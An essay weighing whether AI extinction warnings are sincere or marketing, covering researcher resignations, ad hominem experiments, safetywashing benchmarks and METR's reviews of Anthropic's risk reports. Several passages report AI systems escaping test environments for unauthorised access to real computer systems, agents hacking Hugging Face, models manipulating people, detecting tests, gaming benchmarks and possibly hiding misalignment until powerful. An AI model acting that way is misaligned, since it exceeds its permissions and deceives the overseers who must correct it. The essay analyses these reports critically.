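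Experiments differ in the same way. If a company says that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly in internal tests, but publishes neither the model nor the transcripts, its evidence is like the roofer's meter reading. The argument rests entirely on the company's word, so discrediting that word discredits the argument. If the company publishes enough for strangers to repeat the test, they no longer need to trust the company.

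Some cases are in between. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The announcements could be seen as advertisements for very clever models, but a false account would have been risky to invent because the owners of those systems could have contradicted it. Both companies also said they were pausing some of their evaluations.

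A speaker with a stake in the outcome can also mislead people using only true statements. The roofer might show you photographs of three cracked tiles and none of the 2,000 good ones. Companies and campaigners both choose which incidents and test results to publish. A speaker's interest is therefore a reason to look for what they left out, which takes more effort than dismissing them.

### Marketing, or a bid for regulation

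The people who call these warnings marketing are usually critics of the industry. In a 2025 report, the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of technology companies, argued that companies keep saying AGI is months or weeks away because the promise is central to their pitch to investors. It argued that warnings about extinction often have the same effect, making flawed systems look all-powerful and encouraging the idea that the United States must beat China in an arms race. Bender and Hanna, who call doomers and boosters flip sides of the same coin, have similarly argued that talk of extinction suits technology companies.

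The AI Now Institute has some good evidence that AGI is a commercial idea. It cites a report that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits. It also recalls the Strategic Computing Initiative, a failed programme of the 1980s on which the Reagan administration spent a billion dollars because it hoped for new military capabilities and was anxious about Japan. But that history is a better reason to doubt companies' promises than their warnings, since a programme can fail because the technology is too weak, and people don't tend to fear weak technology.

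Most of this is about the effects of the warnings, whatever the speakers' motives. The report also contains some evidence about AI itself, from a survey of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76% said that scaling up current methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Who makes money from the word "AGI" isn't evidence about whether AGI is near, but a survey like this is the right kind of evidence for doubting that it is. The survey dates from early 2025, though, well before AI systems proved major theorems.

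Andreessen makes the regulation charge from the opposite side. His essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, which his investment firm a16z published in June 2023, compares people who worry about AI to the supporters of Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol in the 1920s. Some were "Baptists", who sincerely believed that drink was ruining society, and others were "bootleggers", who profited from the ban by selling alcohol illegally. In the AI debate, as SiliconANGLE (2023) summarises him, the Baptists are the missionaries of a moral panic and the bootleggers are those who take advantage of it. Andreessen says the bootleggers usually win because they get regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they were supposed to restrain.

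Andreessen's main example is banking. After the 2008 financial crisis, reformers wanted to break up banks that were "too big to fail". Congress passed the Dodd-Frank Act, and Andreessen says the big banks co-opted it and are now much larger. The crisis was real, so if his account is right, it shows that companies can capture the response to a genuine danger. He says himself that the bootleggers can use the Baptists as cover "even when the Baptists are right". A reader who accepts all this has an excellent reason to ask which companies could afford to comply with a proposed AI law, but does not yet have a reason to think that AI is safe.

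Andreessen seems to know this, because he writes that impugning people's motives isn't enough and that we should consider their arguments on their merits. On the merits, he argues that AI is a machine and isn't alive, so it has no goals and no more wants to kill anyone than a toaster does. This at least addresses the alignment claim, but not strongly. The boat that went in circles and caught fire wasn't alive either, and it still pursued a score in a way its designers hadn't intended.

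He then says that the Baptists' position is so extreme that he will question their motives after all. He suggests that people who build AI and also warn about it are boasting, and quotes John von Neumann's remark about Robert Oppenheimer's guilt over the atomic bomb: "Some people confess guilt to claim credit for the sin." The example weakens his case, because although Oppenheimer may well have been vain, the bomb was as dangerous as he said.

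Andreessen adds that AI safety experts "are paid to be doomers", and that the movement resembles an apocalyptic cult. A salary gives people a reason not to change their minds. But people also choose jobs that suit what they already believe, and we don't ignore cardiologists' warnings because they earn their living treating heart disease. It would help to know whether a safety researcher who concluded that the danger was small could publish that result and keep her job.

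Readers who apply Andreessen's test should discount his own word too. His firm invests in technology companies, and *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023) reports that he wrote the essay because a "hysterical freakout" had arrived in Washington. So an investor who would benefit from light regulation was trying to persuade the people who write regulations. His financial interest isn't evidence that AI is dangerous, and it doesn't affect his argument about toasters.

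Others have repeated his charge since. In October 2025 David Sacks, an investor then advising the White House on AI, accused Anthropic on X of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". In September 2026, after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a warning about human extinction, Stauffer (2026) noted in *Real Threat or PR Stunt?*, a post on a conservative blog, that such warnings coincided with a push for new regulations. They did, but we would expect that even if the warnings were sincere, because someone who believes that a technology could kill everyone will presumably ask the government to act.

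The two versions of the charge are hard to reconcile. In one, companies talk about extinction to attract investment and keep regulators away from the harm they do now. In the other, they do it to bring regulators in. A company could want both if it hoped for rules that would cost it little and ruin smaller rivals. But a critic can easily end up explaining any behaviour by greed, so that asking for rules counts as capture, opposing them as evasion, a warning as advertising and silence as a cover-up. If greed is equally likely to produce any behaviour, then what a company does is no evidence of its motives. A better test is to compare what people with different interests say.

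### People who gave something up

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before his shares would have vested. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told her. He appears to belong in the bottom row of the table.

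But he still owns shares in OpenAI, where he used to work. He stands to gain from his warning if frightening people about AI raises the value of AI companies, and to lose if it brings regulation or scares customers away. We can't tell which until we know how such warnings affect share prices, and critics who call his warning marketing assume that they raise them. He may also have an interest in attention, since his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight.

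Coxon wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a "marketing stunt". Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, reports that Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment science, publicly replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. This is quite good evidence that some insiders are sincere, so it weakens the marketing charge against them. It is weaker evidence that they are right, because people have given up fortunes for mistaken beliefs before.

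An insider's testimony is most valuable when it concerns what he saw himself, and Coxon was more restrained about that. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to keep ahead of its competitors, but that he worried about what the pressure to race would do in future. He also said that models "know when they're being tested". Outsiders can investigate that claim with any publicly available model, so they don't need to know what shares he owns to assess it.

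David Robinson made a different complaint when he left OpenAI the following month. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he had spent three and a half years there and wrote in The Atlantic that AI companies aren't "nearly careful enough". He wants them to be as rigorous as nuclear power plants, and says OpenAI rushes from one launch to the next without leaving enough room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices. Simon (2026) interviewed him for the American radio network NPR in *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*.

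A Chinese account of the resignation, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), quotes readers who weren't impressed. One proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should have to disclose how many shares they own and how many they have sold. Another joked that Robinson had made enough money from AI and could now say what he liked about it.

The first suggestion is reasonable, because shares that someone still owns affect how much we should trust what they say about the company. The joke works less well as a criticism, because a person who has already sold his shares and can speak freely is the sort of witness we want. Discovering a conscience after getting rich may reflect badly on Robinson's character, but it gives him no motive to lie about OpenAI.

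People who leave may also be unable to show their evidence. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI had just parted with three safety researchers, saying they had mishandled sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, the company's chief futurist until July, objected that the nature of the information mattered a great deal. Swoboda and colleagues mention a 2024 complaint to the American financial regulator, in which whistleblowers alleged that OpenAI had used restrictive agreements to keep employees from reporting safety risks. A company that wanted its staff to advertise the dangers of its products would be unlikely to use such agreements, but they also leave the public relying too often on former employees' word.

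Academics with no stake in an AI company avoid some of these problems. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Company executives signed it, but so did academics, politicians and others who, as Swoboda and colleagues note, don't share the executives' potential interests. The marketing charge can't explain those signatures. Andreessen would reply that universities and think tanks pay people to attack AI. Academics do like grants and attention, but they can also get both by arguing that the danger is exaggerated, so their interests don't obviously favour one answer.

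### Experiments on personal attacks

Psychologists have tested how people respond when someone attacks a speaker instead of a claim. In *The effect of ad hominem attacks on the evaluation of claims*, Barnes, Johnston and colleagues (2018) showed scientific claims to 439 American students and later to 199 other American adults. In one example, a Dr. Martinez claimed that a chemical in a brand of foot powder reduces the risk of some cancers. The researchers invented the claims or chose obscure ones so that nobody would already have firm opinions on them.

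Each participant saw six claims without an attack and six with one. The attack on the foot powder claim, for instance, might be that the study had no control group, or that Dr. Martinez had been a paid consultant for the manufacturer for over eight years. Participants rated each claim from 1 (strongly favour) to 6 (strongly oppose) and were told to judge the truth of the claim, not the scientist. The table gives the average loss of support, in points on that scale.

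| What participants learned | Students | Other adults |
|---|---|---|
| The study had a serious flaw | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| The scientist made up data in this research | 0.70 | 0.67 |
| The scientist made up data in an earlier paper | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| The scientist had a financial conflict of interest | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| The scientist's degree came from a university with low standards | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Colleagues considered the scientist sloppy | 0.15 | 0.12 |

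The small effects in the last two rows could be due to chance, and so could the differences among the first four. So a consulting fee did about as much damage as proof that the scientist had made up the data.

It was reasonable for participants to lose some confidence, since all they knew about the foot powder was what Dr. Martinez had reported. But the two attacks shouldn't have had the same effect, because made-up data is no evidence, while a paid consultant's data may be perfectly good. It's also strange that sloppiness made so little difference, since a careless scientist can easily be wrong without any motive. If people judge AI warnings the same way, they will pay too much attention to who owns shares and too little to who understands machine learning.

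The experiments can't show whether participants drew the third conclusion, that the claims were false. To find out, Barnes and colleagues would have had to ask how plausible each claim seemed before any scientist endorsed it. Participants treated Dr. Martinez's fee as evidence that foot powder doesn't prevent cancer only if they ended up finding the claim less plausible than they did before the endorsement. Unlike readers of Carlsmith, the participants also had no argument they could check for themselves.

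Other experiments suggest that people can tell when a personal attack is relevant. *Toward an experimental account of argumentation* (Lillo-Unglaube, Canales-Johnson and colleagues, 2014) describes one in which participants read short conversations. In one conversation, a divorce lawyer predicts a criminal's sentence and adds that as a lawyer he knows these things. A friend answers that the lawyer doesn't practice criminal law. The reply is fair because the lawyer had asked the friend to trust his expertise. In another, a museum curator says that a renovated building is perfectly safe, and a journalist answers that the curator knows about art but not about buildings. The curator hadn't mentioned his expertise, and participants judged attacks of this kind to be neither reasonable nor unreasonable.

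That verdict on the journalist seems about right to me. The curator hadn't appealed to his authority, but he hadn't produced an engineer's report either, so his listeners were relying on his word anyway. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* describes a later experiment of this kind, which measured how far people changed their beliefs and found them "extremely sensitive" to whether the evidence was relevant.

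In *Because Hitler Did It!* (2012), Adam Harris, Anne Hsu and Jens Koed Madsen used probability to analyse guilt by association, taking as their example the argument that a policy must be bad because Hitler favoured it. The argument's strength depends on how much more likely he was to favour a policy if it was bad than if it was good. In three experiments, participants' ratings of such arguments came close to the calculated values, whether the calculations used participants' own probabilities or frequencies the researchers supplied.

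Suppose a dictator adopted 30 of every 100 bad policies open to him and 10 of every 100 good ones. Learning that he adopted a policy should triple the odds that it's bad, which raises an initial 50% to 75%. But if he built roads as readily as any other ruler, learning that he built them shouldn't change our view of roads. Andreessen mentions that Sam Bankman-Fried gave money to the AI risk movement. This counts against the alignment claim only if Bankman-Fried was more likely to fund a worry when it was unfounded. His fraud conviction is a good reason not to trust him with money, but it doesn't show that he favored unfounded worries.

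### The distraction argument

Some critics object to extinction warnings because other problems get neglected while people discuss them. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and that serious discussion of "actual risks" is constructive.

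Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk has four effects. It increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they call for self-regulation, helps companies steer public debate towards future risks, and leads politicians to legislate for future AI.
2. If it has these effects, it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.
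3. So it distracts people from the harm that AI does today.

They doubt every part of the first premise. Investment in generative AI did grow nearly eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the worry. Executives dominate many policy debates because they are rich and powerful. Companies also respond to present harms when their brands are at stake, as Google did in 2024 when it switched off an image generator that produced historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed several bills about deepfakes and similar problems but vetoed the one about catastrophic risk.

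They reject the second premise because attention isn't a fixed quantity, and worrying about one danger of AI may lead people to think about others. They concede there may be some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want to spend money on cleaning up training data, which might do nothing to prevent a takeover.

These are mostly examples, and a critic could choose others. The vetoed bill is weaker evidence than it seems, because legislators spent time on it before the governor vetoed it. Steady or growing interest in present harms doesn't prove that there was no distraction either, since interest might otherwise have grown faster. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which in 2023 called for a pause in AI development. Readers can check the examples without trusting him, but they might reasonably wonder which ones he and his coauthors left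 out.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested part of the argument on 10,800 people in three online experiments, mostly in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated outcomes of AI, including catastrophes and harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs.

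The frightening headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. In the first experiment, participants also rated AI as slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, whereas distraction from those harms should have lowered the ratings. In every group of the third experiment, people thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harm than a catastrophe.

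In the second experiment, however, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. After correction for the number of hypotheses tested, the p-value was 0.051, just above the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. There was no such drop in the third experiment, which was larger. The paper's title therefore slightly overstates the findings, while the text claims only that there is no *consistent* evidence of distraction.

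A more important limit is that a participant can give the highest rating to both extinction and bias, whereas a newspaper has only one front page and a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings. The distraction argument is largely about editors, legislators and funders. Reading five headlines also can't reproduce the effect of years of coverage. Hoes and Gilardi have shown that reading about extinction probably doesn't make ordinary people care much less about present harms, but a critic could accept this and still object that hearings on extinction displace hearings on present harms.

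Warning of extinction may not be a very good way to get attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise the public for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They also argue that concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. If so, campaigners who want public support are wasting some of their effort on extinction, as are any companies that hope to frighten voters into demanding regulation.

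Suppose the distraction argument is right, and every hour a government spends on extinction is an hour it would have spent on biased algorithms. That still isn't evidence about whether AI systems will pursue goals their makers didn't intend, just as a town council's neglect of potholes while it debates flooding isn't evidence about the height of the river. Likewise, a safety advocate who complains that talk of bias distracts people from extinction may be right, but this gives nobody a reason to think the algorithms are fair.

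To decide how to spend its evening, the council still needs to know how likely a flood is. The potholes can wait if the river is about to burst its banks, but otherwise debating the flood is a waste of time. When *Nature*'s editors contrasted existential risks with "actual" ones, they took it for granted that an existential catastrophe wouldn't happen.

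## Whether safety research and capabilities research can be judged as one

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind employ some people to make AI safer and others to make it more powerful. Some critics see this as a single project whose members warn about a danger while creating it.

The usual definitions of safety and capabilities research classify work by its aim, but we can also classify it by its effect. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, would reserve the name "safety research" for work that improves safety separately from general ability. The two methods can classify the same work differently. For example, a researcher who hopes to prevent a catastrophe may mostly make a chatbot more capable, and a company that only wants fewer complaints may fix a dangerous fault.

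### Training on human feedback

The best-known example of the overlap is reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Shane Legg and Dario Amodei, wanted to give an AI a goal that nobody could easily write down as a score. They showed people pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and asked which looked more like a backflip. A second model learned to predict the answers, and they trained the robot to do whatever that model rated highly. It learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons. The aim was alignment, because the researchers were trying to solve the problem that had made the boat go in circles and catch fire.

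In 2022 OpenAI reported using the method on language models. People preferred the answers of a model trained this way with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The smaller model also followed their instructions much better. OpenAI trained ChatGPT in a similar way and released it at the end of that year, and its rivals hurried to catch up. Sterri and Skjelbred write in *Automation and Its Discontents* that such techniques have arguably been crucial for making AI reliably useful, and therefore for its commercial success.

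Skorburg (2026), in *Will AI Harm Us?*, describes a similar process in driverless taxis. Waymo's cars first had to be reliable enough to drive in sunny suburbs of Phoenix, where the roads were new and laid out on a grid. Driving there gave Waymo data that simulators couldn't provide, and Waymo used it to train cars for more difficult places. Skorburg also thinks AI agents are currently too unreliable to take over the world. If so, an engineer who makes agents more reliable prevents everyday accidents and makes the agents more useful, but also removes an obstacle to a takeover.

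### People who feared AI and helped to build it

Many people have also been involved in both kinds of research. Legg said in 2011, a year after co-founding DeepMind, that AI was his number one risk for the century. Jaan Tallinn, who helped develop Skype and later co-founded a centre at Cambridge to study existential risk, invested early in DeepMind and led Anthropic's first large funding round. Sam Altman wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, and co-founded OpenAI that December. Amodei, who had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety, left OpenAI and started Anthropic with several colleagues. Open Philanthropy and Sam Bankman-Fried supplied some of the money.

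People who worried about AI helped create the leading AI companies. Critics use this record to argue that safety work speeds up AI, that people who build AI can't believe their own warnings, or that the warnings are false, but each of these conclusions needs different evidence.

### Whether safety work speeds up AI

To know whether something sped up AI, we have to estimate what would have happened without it. The record of founders and investors is mostly about starting companies. Tallinn's money may have brought AGI closer, but we can't infer from that whether a university group studying deception in models does the same.

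Human feedback is a better example, though the size of its effect is uncertain. Without it, companies could still have taught models to follow instructions, but less well, by training them on good answers that people had written. That might have delayed a product like ChatGPT by months or years.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that safety work could backfire even if it added nothing to capabilities. As Sterri and Skjelbred present it, the argument goes roughly like this:

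1. Humanity's survival may depend on a ban on research that makes AI more capable.
2. People are unlikely to support a ban until they see AI do serious harm.
3. Safety work prevents accidents that would have served as warnings.
4. So safety work may make a ban less likely and extinction more likely.

Cappelen and his co-authors suggest it might be better to let accidents happen and use them to campaign for a ban. Sterri and Skjelbred doubt that it's permissible to let people come to serious harm for the sake of a ban that may never come, or may not be needed. They also doubt the strategy would work. Companies could dismiss a small accident as a technical glitch, and a very large one might come too late for a ban to help. There might also be no warning if a misaligned system behaves well until it is powerful enough to stop pretending.

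The events of 2026 give some support to both sides. Benton mentions in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (2026) that hundreds of OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and that Anthropic's models manipulated people on the internet. According to Cotra's *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), such incidents and the speed of recent progress led a number of researchers and industry leaders to conclude that AI development should slow down soon, which fits premise 2. But the companies had safety teams when these accidents happened, so safety work hadn't removed the warnings. Anthropic also reacted much as Sterri and Skjelbred feared. According to a list of complaints quoted by Mowshowitz, the company sent Congress a letter, which it later walked back, calling its incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

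Safety work can also slow capabilities down. Cotra notes that OpenAI and Anthropic reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the incidents. Some safety work seems to add little to what models can do. Ren and colleagues cite methods that make models much harder to trick without necessarily making them more capable in general.

But even checking for danger may help developers. When METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that the information "could accelerate other AI developers". That may be true, but a company would also have commercial reasons to keep such information from competitors, and outsiders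 can't tell how much of it was dangerous to publish.

### What safety benchmarks measure

Ren and colleagues tested whether common measures of safety were actually measuring capability. They took the scores of 26 chatbots on a dozen tests of knowledge and reasoning and found the single combination of scores that best separated the models. This "capabilities score" captured about 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then ranked the models by capability and by their results on safety benchmarks, and calculated how closely the rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and 0% means they are unrelated. A negative correlation means more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

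The table gives their results for two alignment benchmarks. In Chatbot Arena, people vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. In MT-Bench, a language model grades answers to 80 questions. The other rows are for comparison.

| What Ren and colleagues compared | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Maths scores on the SAT and ACT, two American college admission tests | 81.5% |
| MT-Bench and the capabilities score | 78.7% |
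| Capabilities benchmarks with each other, on average | 67.5% |
| Chatbot Arena and the capabilities score | 62.1% |

Ren and colleagues count only correlations below 40% as low, so both alignment benchmarks overlap heavily with capability. A company could train a larger model, see its alignment scores rise, and advertise the result as progress on safety. They call this safetywashing. Most of them worked at the Center for AI Safety, so this criticism of safety research comes from people who worry about AI.

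The study doesn't show that safety research makes models more capable. A model that knows more will probably give answers people like better, even if no safety researcher has worked on it. The correlations are therefore better evidence that capabilities work can pass for safety work than that safety work speeds up AI. Both benchmarks in the table measure which answers people or models prefer, so a system could score well and still seek power when it had the chance.

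The study's models are now more than two years old, and another problem with benchmarks has since emerged. Cotra writes that although companies report results on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training just taught the models to game them. A good score might then reflect how well a model learned to game the benchmark more than its safety or general ability.

### Whether builders believe their own warnings

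In a speech to the UN Security Council in September 2026, Yoshua Bengio complained that AI companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but say they are locked in a race to make them more powerful (Bengio, in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). Someone who accepts the argument for building AGI first can fear the technology and build it without contradiction, so the companies may mean what they say about the risks.

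Suppose a researcher thinks that if she stays out of the race, a careless company will build AGI first, with a 20% chance of catastrophe. If she joins a careful company, it will have an even chance of winning, and its AGI would carry only a 10% risk. Her estimate of the overall risk is then 15%. If the extra competition adds three percentage points whoever wins, the risk rises to 18%. By her own figures, she should still join despite the high risk, because 18% is less than 20%. If the competition adds six points instead, the total is 21% and she should stay out.

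Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, defended a version of this argument in October 2026, in a reply that Mowshowitz reproduces. He calls the strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that companies can build AI responsibly. He says this is "hugely more effective" if the company is at the frontier. As evidence of sincerity, he lists decisions that he says cost Anthropic money, such as supporting SB 53, a California AI safety law, and adding strong safeguards against biological weapons to its models.

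His critic Nathan Calvin had made a different list, which included heavy spending on speeding up AI research, an end to the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop, and the comment that "you can't do safety from second place". Somebody who sincerely believed in the race to the top could have done and said everything on both lists, but so could somebody who mainly wanted to win. The argument can also justify too much, because anyone who thinks going faster is always responsible when rivals are worse will never find a reason to stop. Benton, who worked on safety at Anthropic, believes that competition pushes every leading company, even the careful ones, to underinvest in safety.

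There is more direct evidence about what the staff believe. Some of them publicly backed Jacob Coxon's warning when he resigned from Anthropic, as Nolan reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (2026). Coxon described an atmosphere "of almost resignation", in which people accept that the race is happening and try to make their own work as safe as possible. They may not think their company improves the odds, so they are not necessarily following the race argument, but they don't seem to be pretending to worry.

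Bengio's history gives the critics some support. He says he played down the danger for a long time so that he could keep doing the work he loved, and he calls this motivated reasoning. So building AI can make people less willing to believe it is dangerous. But a builder who reasons this way would tend to reassure the public, as Bengio did, and the critics' charge of hypocrisy is against builders who warn the public.

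The policies people support can also be a poor guide to what they fear about AI. Sterri and Skjelbred want a ban on advanced AI research and think that sudden job losses could unite workers behind one. They note that this might, in the short run, mean supporting accelerationist policies and opposing measures that soften the effects of automation. Someone who saw only these policies could easily mistake them for Andreessen's.

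### Whether the warnings are false

Suppose a mountain guide warns that a slope could avalanche and then leads a party up it. Her decision is some evidence that the slope is safer than she says, because she knows the snow and is risking her own life. The evidence would be much weaker if she lived below the slope and other parties were already climbing it, because she would be in danger even at home. She might then be climbing to lead everyone along the safest route. AI researchers who accept the race argument think they are in this second position.

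If a critic proved that the guide didn't believe her own warning, we should stop counting it as evidence. The slope could still avalanche.

The claim that safety work speeds up AI gives even less support to the conclusion that the warnings are false, because extra speed makes a catastrophe more likely only if the danger is real. Suppose a safety technique cuts the chance of catastrophe from 10% to 7% but brings AGI forward by a year, and losing that year of preparation adds two percentage points. The total is then 9%, so the technique still helps. If losing the year adds four points, the total is 11% and the technique does more harm than good. Both calculations start from a danger of 10%. A critic who thinks the danger is zero can object to faster AI for other reasons, such as lost jobs, but can't consistently complain that safety researchers are making extinction more likely.

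### Why METR thought the risk was low

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's *Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic had raised its rating of misalignment risk in its models from "very low" to "low". The report supports the "low" rating with separate claims about capabilities, alignment and safeguards. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong abilities they can use covertly, that unnoticed severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from less pervasive kinds of misalignment.

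Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this case for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was low, as Anthropic said, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Based on examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

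The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could also have vetoed publication, but Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed no conclusions.

The reason for a low risk matters because some reasons last longer than others. The table shows two invented models, each with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. That figure is the product of three probabilities: that the model is capable enough to cause one, that it is then misaligned, and that the safeguards then fail. The last column shows the risk if the next version is certain to be capable enough and the other two probabilities stay the same.

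| Model | Capable enough | Misaligned | Safeguards fail | Risk now | Risk of next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, with unreliable alignment | 1% | 20% | 50% | 0.1% | 10% |
| Strong, with reliable alignment | 50% | 0.4% | 50% | 0.1% | 0.2% |

Jurkovic and colleagues interpret Anthropic's models as more like the first row. If so, capabilities research would gradually remove the main reason for thinking the models safe, and safety research would have to provide another. A critic who judges both kinds of research as one can't account for the possibility that one succeeds while the other fails, or for how the risk depends on which is ahead.

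This protection shows signs of weakening. Anthropic acknowledges, as one limit of its assessment, that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but judged it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for AI that automates AI research. The blog post on the risk report adds that the company's best task-based tests of this ability had become too easy to be informative.

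Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had been more positive about alignment itself. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), he wrote that he thought most language models of the time were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. He and METR's reviewers were judging different models a year apart, so they may not disagree. The good behaviour of current systems doesn't prove that the alignment problem is solved, and it isn't evidence that Hubinger's worry about later systems is insincere.

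### Bengio's call to leave

On 8 October 2026 Bengio published *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, an open letter to the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. Bengio (2026) accepts that AI could escape human control and is, if anything, more alarmed than the companies. He criticizes the safety work inside them, which he says isn't slowing the race enough because it sometimes conflicts with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship.

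Bengio also rejects the race argument. American companies say China mustn't get to self-improving AI first, and each says it must get there before the others because only it would behave morally. Bengio replies that neither country and none of the companies are prepared to build AI safely. If he is right, the careful company in the earlier example doesn't exist, and the researcher who joined it has only added to the competition. He says the chief executives' actions "are not the actions of leaders who truly believe they have a choice", which would make them fatalists, but he doesn't accuse them of faking their fear.

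Whether safety-minded staff should take Bengio's advice to leave AI companies depends partly on what their work does. Their leaving will slow the race a little if their work mostly makes models easier to sell. But if it mostly catches dangerous faults, the company may go just as fast and catch fewer of them. Bengio concedes there are reasons to stay, above all that insiders have far more information and resources than the public. Amodei would add that a company at the frontier can raise standards for everyone. Both men think AI could be catastrophic, but they disagree about whether people who share that view can do more good inside the companies or outside.

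Staff who leave AI companies can still work on safety. Benton left Anthropic's safety team to join METR, where he can study the companies' systems without helping to sell them. Bengio is recruiting for LawZero, a non-profit he founded in Montreal, so he has an interest in persuading people to leave, though he states it openly. He says Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to LawZero.

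Bengio's LawZero is itself trying to build AI that is safe by design and won't scheme against people. Anyone who argues that nobody can sincerely fear AI and also build it would have to say that Bengio's fear is insincere too. His own objection to the companies is narrower. It concerns their shareholders and the race they are in, and he says LawZero has no shareholders and is running a different race.
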